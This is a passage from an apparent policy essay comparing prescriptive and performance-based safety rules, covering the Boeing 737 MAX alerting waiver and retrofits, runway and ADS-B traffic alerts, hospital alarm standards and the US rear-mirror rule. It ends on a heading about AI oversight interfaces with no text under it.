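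The exception weakened the basis for the assumption. FAA guidance lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly, in part because the manufacturer must show that its controls and warnings minimise crew errors. On the MAX, the FAA allowed the assumption while excusing the alerting system from parts of the modern rule. The people who granted the exception and those who reviewed the assessment might have noticed this problem if they had compared their decisions.

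### Congress prescribes an alerting function

The MAX returned to service with new software, procedures and training. The FAA's review of the changes included reports on compliance with section 25.1302 and a separate evaluation of alerting under section 25.1322. But according to the document the Senate committee published, better procedures and training took the place of design changes that would meet the latest alerting rule.

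Congress had meanwhile legislated on alerting in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act barred the FAA from certifying any large aircraft after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern alerting system. PolicyRisk's *§44744 Flight Crew Alerting* reproduces the current wording, which requires the system, at a minimum, to display and differentiate among warnings, cautions and advisories, and to include functions that help the crew prioritise corrective actions and respond to failures.

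In the terms used for the engine-fire rules, this is a prescriptive rule about functions. It requires the aircraft to have a certain kind of alerting system but does not specify colours, sounds or layout. It also sets no criterion for the crew's performance, so a manufacturer could supply a system that does little to help the crew prioritise and still argue that it had complied. Its main advantage over section 25.1322 is that the FAA cannot grant an exception from it. The FAA interprets the ban as covering amended certificates as well as new ones, as long as the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020 (Federal Register, 2025). A manufacturer that puts new engines on an old airliner can no longer avoid these functions the way Boeing did with the MAX.

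Congress had expected the FAA to certify every version of the MAX before the deadline. Closer scrutiny slowed the work, and by mid-2022 neither the smallest version, the MAX 7, nor the largest, the MAX 10, had approval. Boeing warned that it might cancel them. Congress then had to decide, with little help, whether a particular cockpit was safe enough. An FAA spokesperson said "Our hands are tied by the wording of the law", while Senator Maria Cantwell asked the agency to say what the highest safety standards required. Writing a design requirement into a statute makes exceptions harder to get, but it has the drawback that politicians, instead of engineers, decide the difficult cases.

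### The argument for one alerting system

Boeing argued that changing the MAX 10 alone could make flying more dangerous. Al Madar, who led its safety management work, said pilots would switch between aircraft with different warning systems. Boeing also argued that Congress had meant the law for future aircraft, not for the MAX family.

The argument about mixed fleets applies the best reason for uniform displays to a single family of aircraft. It is stronger here than for colours on Boeing and Airbus aircraft, because a 737 pilot might fly two versions in the same week without the separate training that a new type requires. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, supported a common flight deck, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *ALPA Supports Common Boeing 737 MAX Flight Deck*.

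The Allied Pilots Association, which represents pilots at American Airlines, disagreed. According to Godlewski's *Pilots Union Opposes Boeing 737 MAX Exemption*, the union argued that modern alerting systems reduce "startle-effect and confusion" when something fails. It rejected Boeing's claim that the new system would confuse pilots and referred to the fatal MAX accidents, in which the system Boeing wanted to keep had already confused pilots.

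The reply is good but does not fully answer Boeing. The accidents show that the old system can confuse crews during a failure that sets off many alerts, but not how often pilots would make mistakes when switching between two systems. Boeing had also agreed to make false angle-of-attack readings less likely to set off such alerts, so the risk that worried the union was already smaller than in 2018.

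Boeing's own argument has a larger gap because it supports having one alerting system but not choosing the old one. Boeing could have put a modern system in the MAX 10 and then in every other MAX. That would have been expensive, and pilots who also fly older 737s would still have had two systems to learn. But these objections concern cost and the length of the transition. Applied generally, Boeing's argument would prevent manufacturers from ever improving an alerting system, since the first improved aircraft always differs from the rest.

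Boeing also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because separate training for the MAX 10 would have raised airlines' costs and might have lost Boeing sales to Airbus. The safety argument could still be right, but Boeing's interest is a reason to want evidence for it. A simulator trial like the one suggested earlier for train drivers would have provided some.

In March 2022 Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, and Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA safety engineer, presented Cantwell's committee with a cheaper upgrade. It would have met the current rule but fallen short of the systems in Boeing's newer aircraft. Boeing would still have had to spend heavily to design, test and certify it.

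### The waiver and the retrofits

Congress chose a compromise in December 2022. It exempted every aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, which included the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return, it required "safety enhancements" to the alerting system on the whole MAX family, at Boeing's expense. The statute names two:

- a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system", which gives the aircraft a third source of data on the angle of attack
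- a means to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, so that pilots can silence a false stick shaker.

Equivalent changes are acceptable if the FAA approves them.

The statute thus replaced a general requirement for what an alerting system must do with a much more specific list of equipment for one family of aircraft. The list deals well with the known fault, because the extra data should prevent many false alerts and the switch lets the crew stop the most distracting one. It will help less with an unrelated failure that sets off several genuine alerts, because neither item helps pilots decide which problem to deal with first. The Seattle Times reported in 2022 that the changes would bring the MAX 10 much closer to full compliance with the modern alerting rule but would not achieve it.

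European regulators had obtained Boeing's agreement to both changes while the MAX was grounded, before Congress required them. In January 2021 EASA said that Boeing would introduce them on the MAX 10 and retrofit them to aircraft in service. The US law added fixed deadlines and required Boeing to pay for the changes.

### Where certification and the retrofits stand

The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and alerting system and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, according to the agency announcement reported in CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The approval followed changes to the flight controls, including the enhanced angle-of-attack system. Boeing expects to begin deliveries "in the coming months".

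In both cases, the FAA found that the aircraft met all "applicable" requirements. An aircraft with an exception can still meet that standard, because a requirement from which the FAA has excused it no longer applies. Boeing describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified "to the full extent" of the 2020 act, and mentions the act's demands for better-documented safety assessments and human factors evaluations. Congress waived the act's original deadline for alerting systems, so Boeing's description cannot include that deadline.

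The approval of the MAX 10 also started the clock for the retrofits. In FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a notice to airlines from December 2025, the agency sets out two restrictions. Counting from 20 October 2026, they take effect on these dates:

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2027 | The FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any newly built MAX without the enhancements |
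| 20 October 2029 | Nobody may operate a MAX without them |

The notice covers aircraft registered in the United States. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft worldwide by the end of September 2026. The company says the angle-of-attack system will become standard across the family.

Much of the retrofit is still to come. In the notice, the FAA advised airlines to follow Boeing's existing service bulletins (its instructions for modifying aircraft) as soon as maintenance allowed. But it told them to expect the bulletins for installing the angle-of-attack hardware and a new cockpit panel only after it certified the MAX 10. The agency plans to check that Boeing issues the bulletins in time and that airlines complete the work, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops* (2025).

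Until October 2029, some airlines will probably operate some MAX aircraft with the new switches and others without them. Their pilots will move between slightly different alerting systems, as Boeing warned in 2022, though Boeing had a much larger difference in mind. Airlines could still record how often pilots look for the switches on aircraft that lack them, or forget to use them on aircraft that have them. The FAA has asked airlines to assess the risks of the change through their own safety management systems, which is a management-based measure, but has not asked them to measure how crews perform.

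## The argument from integration

The crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had to interpret several alerts at once, although each alert might have worked well alone. Problems of this kind are the basis of an argument for performance-based certification:

1. The effect of an alert on a crew depends on every other alert, display and procedure on the flight deck.
2. A rule about one component cannot foresee the combinations in which crews will encounter it.
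3. The designer of the aircraft sees the whole flight deck.
4. The designer should therefore decide how alerts look and sound, and the regulator should judge the result by testing the whole flight deck with crews.

A regulator can accept one of the conclusion's two proposals without the other. The FAA already recommends testing the system as a whole, but it also has a rule that reserves red for warnings. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Compliance for Alerts* (2013) collects the FAA's guidance, under which manufacturers should evaluate alerts "in isolation and combination" in a representative flight deck and check that they are compatible with other displays and with multiple warnings. A manufacturer that adds a vibrating alert separate from the existing sounds may have to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts.

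The first two premises are therefore reasons to test combinations. The case for letting the designer choose the presentation rests mainly on the third, but seeing the whole flight deck is not always enough. Boeing designed all of the MAX's alerts, yet its simulator test omitted those that a faulty sensor would set off.

### Ten systems that each pass

Nuisance alerts show how a flight deck can be worse than any of its parts. Suppose a regulator approves any system that gives a nuisance alert on no more than 1% of flights, and an aircraft has ten systems that just meet this limit. If the systems are independent, the chance of at least one nuisance alert on a flight is:

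1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

A pilot who makes 400 flights a year would get a nuisance alert on about 38 of them, compared with four if the aircraft had only one of the systems.

| Number of systems, each at 1% | Flights with at least one nuisance alert | Limit per system that would keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |

Real systems are rarely independent, because they often share sensors and databases. Suppose ten systems each give one nuisance alert on 1% of flights. If the systems are independent, these alerts fall mostly on different flights. In the opposite extreme, they all fall on the same flights, so 1% of flights have ten nuisance alerts and the rest have none. The average is one nuisance alert per ten flights in both cases, and testing one system at a time cannot distinguish them. Frequent single alerts teach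 pilots to ignore the system, while rare bursts can overwhelm them, and either could do more harm.

The last column of the table suggests a reply to the second premise, which is that a regulator could account for the combined effect by setting a stricter limit for each component. But the regulator would have to know how many systems the aircraft will carry, and an airline that later installs an eleventh system would exceed the total limit even if every component met its own.

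The calculation is a reason to let designers decide alert priorities and suppress duplicates. If two systems both detect that a runway is too short, the designer can silence one of them, which neither supplier could safely arrange alone. The calculation is not a reason to let designers choose colours, because it concerns only how alerts behave.

### What the runway-safety subgroup recommended

Runway alerts are a good test of the premises because they are being added to flight decks that already have many other alerts. Some existing products announce the aircraft's position, with callouts such as "On Runway 34L". Others detect that the pilots have lined up with a taxiway or that the runway is too short. A newer kind detects other aircraft on the runway.

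In September 2023 the FAA asked an advisory committee how to require such alerts. The committee's subgroup included airlines, pilots' unions, Airbus, Boeing, equipment suppliers and FAA staff. Its conclusions appear in the FAA's *Recommendation Report* (2024), dated 8 August.

The subgroup recommended that the FAA require newly built large airliners to have equipment that would "notify or alert" the crew when the aircraft lines up with something that is not a runway, with the wrong surface, or with a runway that is too short. It left the start date open. The subgroup prescribed no colours, sounds or wording, and added that the equipment "would not necessarily need to meet the definition of alerts" in section 25.1322.

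It gave no reason for that last point. One plausible reason is that "On Runway 34L" usually indicates that everything is normal, so it fits badly into a ranking of warnings, cautions and advisories. The recommendation also concerned products already on sale, and a looser definition would let more of them qualify. But equipment outside the definition might also be exempt from the rule's requirements on ranking, silencing and nuisance alerts, which are the parts that deal with combinations.

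The subgroup took the first premise seriously. It wanted the FAA and industry to consider how runway alerts relate to existing systems that warn of terrain and other aircraft in flight, and to avoid redundant information at critical moments. It also listed volume, timing and wording as unresolved problems, including differences between American and international phraseology. It warned that runway alerts depend heavily on GPS. One bad GPS signal could therefore cause several false alerts at once, much like the extreme case above.

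Its advice on configuration fits less well with the third premise. Manufacturers would develop a basic set of features during certification, and operators could then configure the alerts to suit their aircraft and routes. This is sensible because a callout that helps at a complicated airport may be a nuisance at a simple one, but it means the flight deck the designer tested may differ from the one pilots use.

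The members agreed that the alerts improve safety on aircraft already in service, and that operators should install them where they can or switch them on if the equipment is already aboard. They could not agree on a mandate, which the NTSB and some members supported. The subgroup observed that some aircraft have outdated electronics and too few years left to justify the expense.

### A simulation of two kinds of alert

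In *Using a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information with Indications and Alerts*, Moertl and McGarry (2011) report an experiment on the newer alerts, which warn of traffic on the runway. They compared directive alerts, which give the crew instructions for resolving a conflict, with non-directive alerts, which indicate only that a conflict exists.

Twenty-four pilots with airline experience took part in early 2009, working in pairs in a fixed simulator. Each pair completed eight scenarios with each kind of alert, in varied order. Some scenarios contained a conflict, such as an aircraft moving onto the runway ahead, in visibility too poor for the pilots to see it. The researchers counted a response as effective if it removed the hazard, for example by aborting the take-off.

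| Measure | Directive | Non-directive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective responses | 60 of 60 | 53 of 59 |
| Average response time, all scenarios | 3.7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Average response time, departures | 2.9 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The differences in effective responses and departure times were statistically significant, but the overall difference in times was not. One non-directive trial is missing because the sound failed.

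In four of the six ineffective responses, pilots continued a take-off. They knew about the aircraft ahead but wanted to avoid stopping at high speed, and two crews thought too little runway remained. In a fifth, a pilot blamed the alert on a nearby aircraft that had not caused it. In the sixth, a crew had just landed when an aircraft approached from behind. The alert surprised the pilot, who stopped on the runway.

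These failures support the first premise. The same alert had different effects depending on the aircraft's speed and on what other traffic the pilots had in mind.

The directive alerts succeeded in all 60 trials, but they may still fail sometimes. If the trials were independent, the earlier formula for trials without failures gives an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate. The same twelve pairs produced all 60 successes, though, and if each pair would always respond in the same way, the limit rises to 22%.

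The researchers also expected non-directive alerts to be safer when wrong, because pilots would look for confirmation before acting. In the last scenario they gave a false alert during take-off, in visibility good enough for the crew to see that the runway was clear. All but two crews aborted, and the kind of alert made no apparent difference. The pilots' opinions were also an imperfect guide to performance. Twenty-one of the 24 preferred a map that showed taxiways as well as runways, but the researchers found no difference between the two maps.

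The integration argument gives regulators good reason to be cautious about concluding from the main result that runway alerts should always be directive. Moertl and McGarry describe no scenario in which another system gave an alert at the same time. Existing overrun systems can command "Max Brakes – Max Reverse" after landing. If another aircraft is approaching from behind, a directive traffic alert might command the same crew to leave the runway quickly. Each command could be the best one for its own hazard, but the crew could not fully obey both. Only a test with both systems aboard would show what crews do in that situation.

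### What the FAA and Congress have done since

The FAA does not appear to have turned the subgroup's main recommendation into a rule by November 2026. AIN's *FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators* (2026) reports that the FAA recommended a callout procedure for some smaller operators that month, following NTSB recommendations after an incursion at New York's JFK airport. An automatic voice may interrupt pilots who speak their own callouts as they cross a runway, so even a procedure adds to what a designer has to integrate. Walsh's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety* (2026) describes a bill that would have the FAA review airport vehicles, training and technology.

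Congress has done more about alerts for traffic in the air. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their position through ADS-B Out. The Associated Press' *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) explains that they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives the broadcasts and can show pilots the aircraft around them. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families*. In AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association, citing the NTSB, said that ADS-B In would have given the airliner's crew about a minute to identify the helicopter instead of 19 seconds.

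The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would have required ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already need ADS-B Out (Congressional Record, 2026). The FAA would have set performance requirements for "integrated" equipment that alerts pilots to traffic in flight and on the airport surface, so the bill also covered the newer runway alerts. It failed in the House in February 2026, falling one vote short of the required two-thirds, according to CBS News.

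In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10, according to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026). The version it voted on, *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines "collision prevention technology" mainly by function. The equipment must have ADS-B In, make the crew aware of surrounding traffic and give audible alerts.

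The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act both prescribe the source of the data, and both leave the FAA to set performance requirements for the equipment. This makes them more alike than AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week* suggested when it contrasted the ROTOR Act's "single technology solution" with the ALERT Act's reliance on performance standards. Neither act sets a criterion for the pilots' performance, such as how soon they must spot an approaching helicopter.

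The ALERT Act does address combinations. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners suppress some alerts below certain altitudes. The bill directs the FAA to study lowering those altitudes and to consider "potentially overlapping alerts" and nuisance alerts. This is a problem of integration, since a lower limit would give earlier notice of a helicopter but add alerts when a landing crew is busiest.

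The bill also contains some prescription. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026), a summary of the March version, describes new standards for spoken traffic alerts. The alerts would give the other aircraft's clock position, relative altitude and range, and state whether it is climbing or descending. Screens would use symbols that show the aircraft's direction. The committee otherwise relied on performance requirements, but here it wanted every supplier to convey the same facts.

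On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft that have ADS-B Out. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that the agreement had not become law and that the terms for military aircraft were still open. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted equipment built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts, instead of portable devices.

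### When nobody designs the whole

The third premise holds only if somebody designs the whole flight deck, which is often untrue for runway alerts. The FAA subgroup found that operators had installed such varied equipment that no common baseline existed. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, Honeywell was preparing one traffic alert for approval in 2025, a competitor was testing another for new Airbus aircraft, and Airbus and Boeing were also working on runway alerts. Southwest was adding runway alerts to almost all of its roughly 800 aircraft, years after Boeing had designed their flight decks.

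The strongest objection to the integration argument is that several companies adding equipment at different times cannot make it consistent with products that do not exist yet. They need an agreed vocabulary, and a regulator may have to prescribe it.

The subgroup's example callouts show the problem. For an aircraft about to land on a taxiway, they include "Caution Taxiway" and "Not A Runway". A pilot could learn either easily, but might hear both in the same week on different aircraft. The word "caution" is also a problem because a caution under section 25.1322 lets the crew respond later, which a pilot about to land on a taxiway cannot do. The subgroup would allow a system to say "caution" without meeting the rule's definition of an alert.

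Defenders of the integration argument could answer that whoever installs new equipment should retest the whole flight deck. That is right in principle, but the number of possible flight decks grows quickly as options are added. Suppose airlines can choose from five optional alerting systems, and two suppliers make a version of each. An aircraft can have either version of each system or neither, which gives 3^5 = 243 possible flight decks. Testing each with five crews would take 1,215 crews, and differences in settings such as alert volume would add more configurations to test.

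If both suppliers must use the same words, timing and priorities, testers can learn a good deal about one version by testing the other, and only 2^5 = 32 combinations remain. A regulator could reasonably start with the aircraft that has all five, where overlaps are most likely. Making it practical to test the whole system is a better argument for prescription than the claim that some particular word is best.

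Standardizing the wording of alerts does not replace testing them together. "Max brakes" and "leave the runway" could both be standard phrases and still conflict. Somebody has to decide which one the crew hears first, and a rule can settle that in advance only for combinations its writers anticipated.

### Who is right, and where

The integration argument is right about a new aircraft whose manufacturer chooses all the alerting equipment and controls later changes. The manufacturer can merge two callouts, delay a third and check the result with crews, and a rule that fixed each callout separately would hinder this. Even then, the manufacturer needs to give alerts the meanings that pilots learned on other aircraft.

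The objection is right about equipment that many suppliers sell for many kinds of aircraft. For this equipment, the regulator should prescribe what has to be the same across suppliers, including the meaning of common phrases, the facts a traffic alert must contain and the order of priority between systems. The installer can choose the rest, but should test the new equipment together with everything already on the flight deck. If the operator can configure the alerts, the approval should state which settings the test covered. Any limit on nuisance alerts should also apply to the whole aircraft, and the airline is in the best position to count them.

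Portable devices are the hardest case. The subgroup considered tablets unsuitable for alerting, partly because they sit outside the pilot's main field of view and are hard to integrate with other alerts, but it still wanted airlines to use them for awareness. Congress has considered a similar compromise for the military. Under a plan summarised by the House Armed Services Committee, most military aircraft would get traffic information on tablets or separate displays within a year, and integrated displays with audible alerts by December 2031. Until then, crews would rely on a screen that may not have been tested with the rest of the cockpit. That is probably still safer than having no traffic display, as long as watching the screen does not stop pilots from looking outside.

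## The argument from technological lag

Suppliers develop new displays faster than regulators rewrite rules. Supporters of performance-based certification can build an argument on that difference:

1. A rule that names a technology changes slowly.
2. Better technology arrives in the meantime.
3. Manufacturers can then use the new technology only through exceptions, which cost more than the variety that a freer rule would allow.
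4. Regulators should therefore require results and leave the technology to designers.

An outdated rule can do harm by blocking a new design or by leaving a gap. For example, a rule that cars must have mirrors blocks a car that has only cameras, so the manufacturer needs an exemption. If a rule covers only lights, a manufacturer may add a spoken warning, but the regulator has no standard for judging it and must write a special condition.

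### The 1977 rule on coloured lights

The original section 25.1322 took effect on 1 February 1977. The FAA's *Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group Task 4* (2002), a file of papers on its revision, reproduces the text. The rule applied only if the flight deck had warning, caution or advisory lights. Warning lights had to be red, caution lights amber and "safe operation" lights green. Other lights could be any colour that pilots would not confuse with these. The head of the FAA could approve something different, and the rule included no criterion for doing so.

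This suited a flight deck on which each light usually reported one thing, such as high oil temperature. But manufacturers later replaced most of the lights with screens that display messages, and added software that ranks alerts and holds back those that don't matter at that stage of the flight. In its 2009 proposal for a new rule, the FAA noted that the old one had no requirements for sounds or vibration, for the information in an alert, for nuisance alerts or for several alerts at once. The old rule's title mentioned advisories, but its text never defined them. It prescribed amber for cautions and left out yellow, a similar color that the industry also used.

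Manufacturers introduced all these systems while the 1977 rule was in force, so the rule evidently did not keep them out. It left a gap, which the FAA filled with special conditions and issue papers, documents that settle how the rules apply to a particular project. The agency complained that this made extra work for applicants and itself. Europe had used the same text since 1981. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 2009-12* (2009) reports that special conditions had made certification there slower and more expensive.

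Neither agency quantified the extra work, but the FAA did estimate what the new rule would cost. Three aircraft manufacturers expected to spend an average of $0.7 million more on designing and certifying each new aircraft, while two designers of alerting systems expected no extra cost. The FAA's summary mentions no savings from special conditions that would become unnecessary, although EASA thought such savings might be significant.

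There may also have been few exceptions to avoid. The FAA expected 0.55 new aircraft designs a year. At that rate, fewer than five would have needed special conditions during the eight and a half years it took to replace the rule, though major modifications to existing aircraft would add to that number. For alerts, exceptions are plausibly a greater burden than variety, but nobody has measured either burden.

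The evidence that the old rule made flying less safe is weaker still. The FAA cites an accident near Detroit on 16 August 1987 in which, by its count, 154 people died. The take-off warning system had failed to warn the crew that the aircraft was not set up correctly, and the agency traces the new rule to that finding. But a warning that never comes on is a reliability problem, and section 25.1322 mainly governs how alerts look and behave once they come on. EASA judged that keeping the old rule, with special conditions where necessary, would have no effect on safety.

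### Where the 34 years went

The old rule lasted almost 34 years. Most of that time passed before the FAA asked anyone to revise it:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before the FAA asked an advisory committee to revise the rule | February 1977 to April 2002 | 25 years 3 months |
| The committee's work | April 2002 to May 2004 | 2 years 1 month |
| The FAA's work on a proposal | May 2004 to July 2009 | 5 years 2 months |
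| Public comment, final text and start date | July 2009 to January 2011 | 1 year 6 months |

The committee did not cause the delay. The FAA gave it 24 months, and it delivered its report three weeks late. The committee's working group had resolved its one serious controversy and thought the project suitable for the agency's "Fast Track" process. The FAA then took more than five years to publish a proposal.

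The new rule combined performance-based and prescriptive requirements. The FAA added requirements on what crews must be able to detect and understand, but it kept red for warnings and amber for cautions. It also removed the power to approve other colours. EASA explains that a single colour standard for future aircraft would avoid problems for pilots who fly several types.

The word "lights" was therefore the part of the 1977 rule that became outdated. The colour requirements carried over easily from lamps to screens, and the regulators made them stricter. This limits the lag argument, which treats all prescriptive rules alike. A rule that requires red for warnings, rather than a red lamp, can outlast lamps and apply for as long as people use colour displays.

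The FAA nearly repeated its mistake in the draft of the new rule, which set the colours only for alerts "shown on multi-color displays". Boeing objected that the committee had deliberately written about functions instead of particular technologies, and pointed out that a master warning light must be red even though it can show only one colour and so is not a multi-colour display. The FAA rewrote the paragraph so that the colours apply to every visual alert, except on displays that cannot show them.

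### Alarms in hospitals

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for alarms on medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, specified short tone sequences at two levels of urgency. *Re-Sounding Alarms* reports that hospitals around the world came to use them. The case for uniform sounds is strong in a hospital, where one ward may have equipment from many manufacturers and a nurse may have to recognise an alarm from a distance.

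But clinicians found the melodies hard to learn. A five-note tune gives no hint whether the problem is with the patient's heart or breathing, so staff had to memorise what each one meant. An auditory icon is a sound that resembles what it stands for, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* compared the two kinds of alarm in simulated cases and found that the icons performed better, which it attributes partly to their being easier to learn and remember. In 2020 the IEC amended the standard to include auditory icons, which it now prefers to the melodies.

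Technological lag explains only part of this problem. According to *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, the equipment of the time limited the sounds that designers could use. Even within those limits, the melodies were needlessly alike, and the standard's writers could have chosen more distinct ones from the start. Testing whether nurses could tell them apart would probably have revealed the problem before manufacturers adopted the melodies.

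The current standard also addresses the lag argument well, because a manufacturer can use its own sounds and still claim compliance if they outperform the standard ones on measures the standard supplies. This option could matter soon, because spoken warnings have outperformed auditory icons in some studies. The FAA's 1977 rule also allowed departures, but a manufacturer could not know in advance what would persuade the agency.

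Allowing manufacturers to replace the standard alarm sounds with better ones can bring back the variety that the standard reduced. If five manufacturers each prove that their own sounds beat the standard set, a nurse on a ward with equipment from all five has five sets to learn. Testing each set separately against the standard would not detect this problem. The benefit of a better set has to be large enough to justify the extra learning, and the amount of extra learning depends on how many other manufacturers also use their own sounds.

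### Mirrors and cameras

The US rear visibility standard is a clearer case of a rule that blocks new designs. eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, as it stood on 4 June 2026, requires every car to have an inside mirror and a driver's-side outside mirror "of unit magnification", meaning flat glass that shows objects at their natural size. The heaviest trucks need a flat mirror of at least 323 square centimetres on each side. Manufacturers may add cameras but cannot use them in place of the mirrors.

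The same standard treats reversing differently, specifying how an image must perform without requiring a camera to produce it. The car must display the area behind it within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse. The image must include test objects at set positions, and three of them must appear at least a twelfth of a degree wide on average from the driver's seat.

UN Regulation 46, which applies in many other countries, allows cameras in place of mirrors. Two petitions, one for light vehicles and one for heavy trucks, asked NHTSA to allow this too and to build on the UN regulation. NHTSA responded in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 111, Rear Visibility* (2019) by asking for public comments, an early step that does not commit it to any action.

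NHTSA has since been studying how people drive with cameras in place of outside mirrors. Volunteers drive one vehicle with cameras and another with ordinary mirrors, on a test track and on public roads, while instruments record where they look and how close they come to other vehicles. The agency is testing cars first, then heavy trucks. NHTSA's *Drivers’ Use of Camera-Based Rear Visibility Systems Versus Traditional Mirrors* shows that the study's approval was renewed in March 2026 and that data collection may continue until March 2029. The agency has not decided whether to change the rule.

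A change to the mirror standard does not seem close either. The US Department of Transportation's list of planned rules, published in July 2026, includes an item on the standard, but the passage quoted in Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, concerns only vehicles without a human driver.

Truck operators have another route, because the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks in commercial service, can grant exemptions from its own mirror rule. PRIA, a service that summarises federal rules, reports that the FMCSA renewed an exemption for one supplier's camera system from January 2025 to January 2030. *FMCSA seeks input on using cameras in place of truck mirrors* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency was again asking for comments on letting fleets replace mirrors with cameras.

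Such exemptions are the best support for the third premise. Each one requires an application and a round of public comment, covers a particular product, and eventually expires. A competitor with an equally good camera would have to apply separately.

### Why a freer rule would remove only part of the lag

Exceptions do allow new designs, and much of the work they require would remain under a performance-based rule. Suppose a manufacturer needs ten weeks to show that crews can use a new display and five more to agree a special condition. A performance-based rule would save the five weeks, but the manufacturer would still have to produce the evidence. It would also have to agree with the regulator on what evidence is enough, as it does under section 25.1302. Pilots can get new features faster on tablets only because tablets are outside the approved design.

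Guidance also becomes outdated, and a performance-based rule depends heavily on it. In July 1987 the FAA issued guidance on electronic displays that covered only cathode-ray tubes. By 2002 the FAA was calling it "clearly outdated", but it did not issue a replacement until June 2007. The replacement came almost 20 years after the original, even though the guidance was not binding and the FAA could have revised it without changing any rule.

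EASA notes that the working group revising the guidance ran out of time to cover systems that give pilots an enhanced or computer-generated view of the outside world. By the time the FAA published the new alerting rule in 2010, a committee was already revising the guidance again to deal with weather displays.

Test methods have the same weakness. The requirement on the reversing image, which applied to all new cars from May 2018, depends on somebody looking at a screen. An image a twelfth of a degree wide serves no purpose in a car with no human driver. The planned change that Sidley describes would instead set "functional requirements" for detecting the test objects. A driverless car is a hard test for any rule because it is a much bigger change than a new kind of screen. But a rule about results must still specify whose results count, and that specification can also become outdated.

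A new rule also has little effect on existing designs. The FAA told manufacturers that minor changes to a flight deck would not require a new alerting scheme under the 2010 rule. Larger changes could still qualify for an exception, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. These limits come from the changed-product rule, so they would have applied even if the alerting rule had contained only performance requirements.

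The second premise, that better technology arrives in the meantime, also needs evidence in each case. The petitions for cameras emphasised fuel economy and gave no objective data on safety, according to FreightWaves' *Trump administration to consider mirrorless trucks*. Removing a truck's large mirrors does reduce drag, but a mirror works without power and shows the road with no delay, while a screen can distort the image or go blank. The slow US rule will have protected people if cameras turn out to be less safe than mirrors, but it will have wasted fuel for years if they are as safe. NHTSA was right to ask for evidence, but the study is slow and may still be collecting data ten years after the 2019 notice.

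### How much of the lag comes from the form of the rule

The FAA received the committee's recommendations for section 25.1322, the more prescriptive rule, in May 2004 and finished the rule in 2010. It received those for section 25.1302, the largely performance-based rule on crew error, in June 2004 and finished that rule in 2013. Two rules are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to expect that regulators can write performance-based rules faster, so any advantage has to come from rewriting them less often.

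If the 1977 rule had been performance-based, requiring alerts that crews can detect and understand, it would have covered screen, voice and vibration alerts without amendment. The FAA would have needed fewer special conditions, but it would still have needed much discussion about how to test each system.

However, prescriptive rules can change quickly, as those for the symbols on ships' electronic charts did. These rules are far more detailed than anything in section 25.1322, but the IHO keeps the symbols in a library of files that ships in service have to update. A new file can often change a colour scheme or an alarm sound too, though it cannot replace hardware such as a car mirror.

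The form of the rule matters most in the mirror standard, where a single word keeps cameras out, but changing that word would not be enough. The standard already requires the driver's-side mirror to show a level road stretching to the horizon from a line 10.7 metres behind the driver's eyes. If NHTSA only replaced "mirror" with "device" in that requirement, a camera with a long delay or a screen that fades in sunlight might pass. The standard also requires mirrors to reflect at least 35% of the light on average, but that measure does not suit a screen that produces its own light. It sets no limit on delay because mirrors did not need one. To write suitable limits for screens, the agency needs to know, for example, how much delay drivers can tolerate, which is the sort of question its study could help to answer. The lack of such evidence would hold up a performance-based rule as well.

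The form of a rule explains why it becomes outdated better than it explains how long it stays outdated. A rule that names a device becomes outdated sooner, so regulators should describe a function or a convention instead where they can. But most of the delay in replacing the 1977 rule occurred because the FAA was slow to start. The agency published guidance on screens in July 1987, so it knew by then that they were replacing lights. It waited almost 15 more years before asking anyone to revise the rule. A requirement to review the rule every ten years would have made the FAA consider a revision in 1987.

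## What AI law requires of oversight interfaces, and how compliance can be tested

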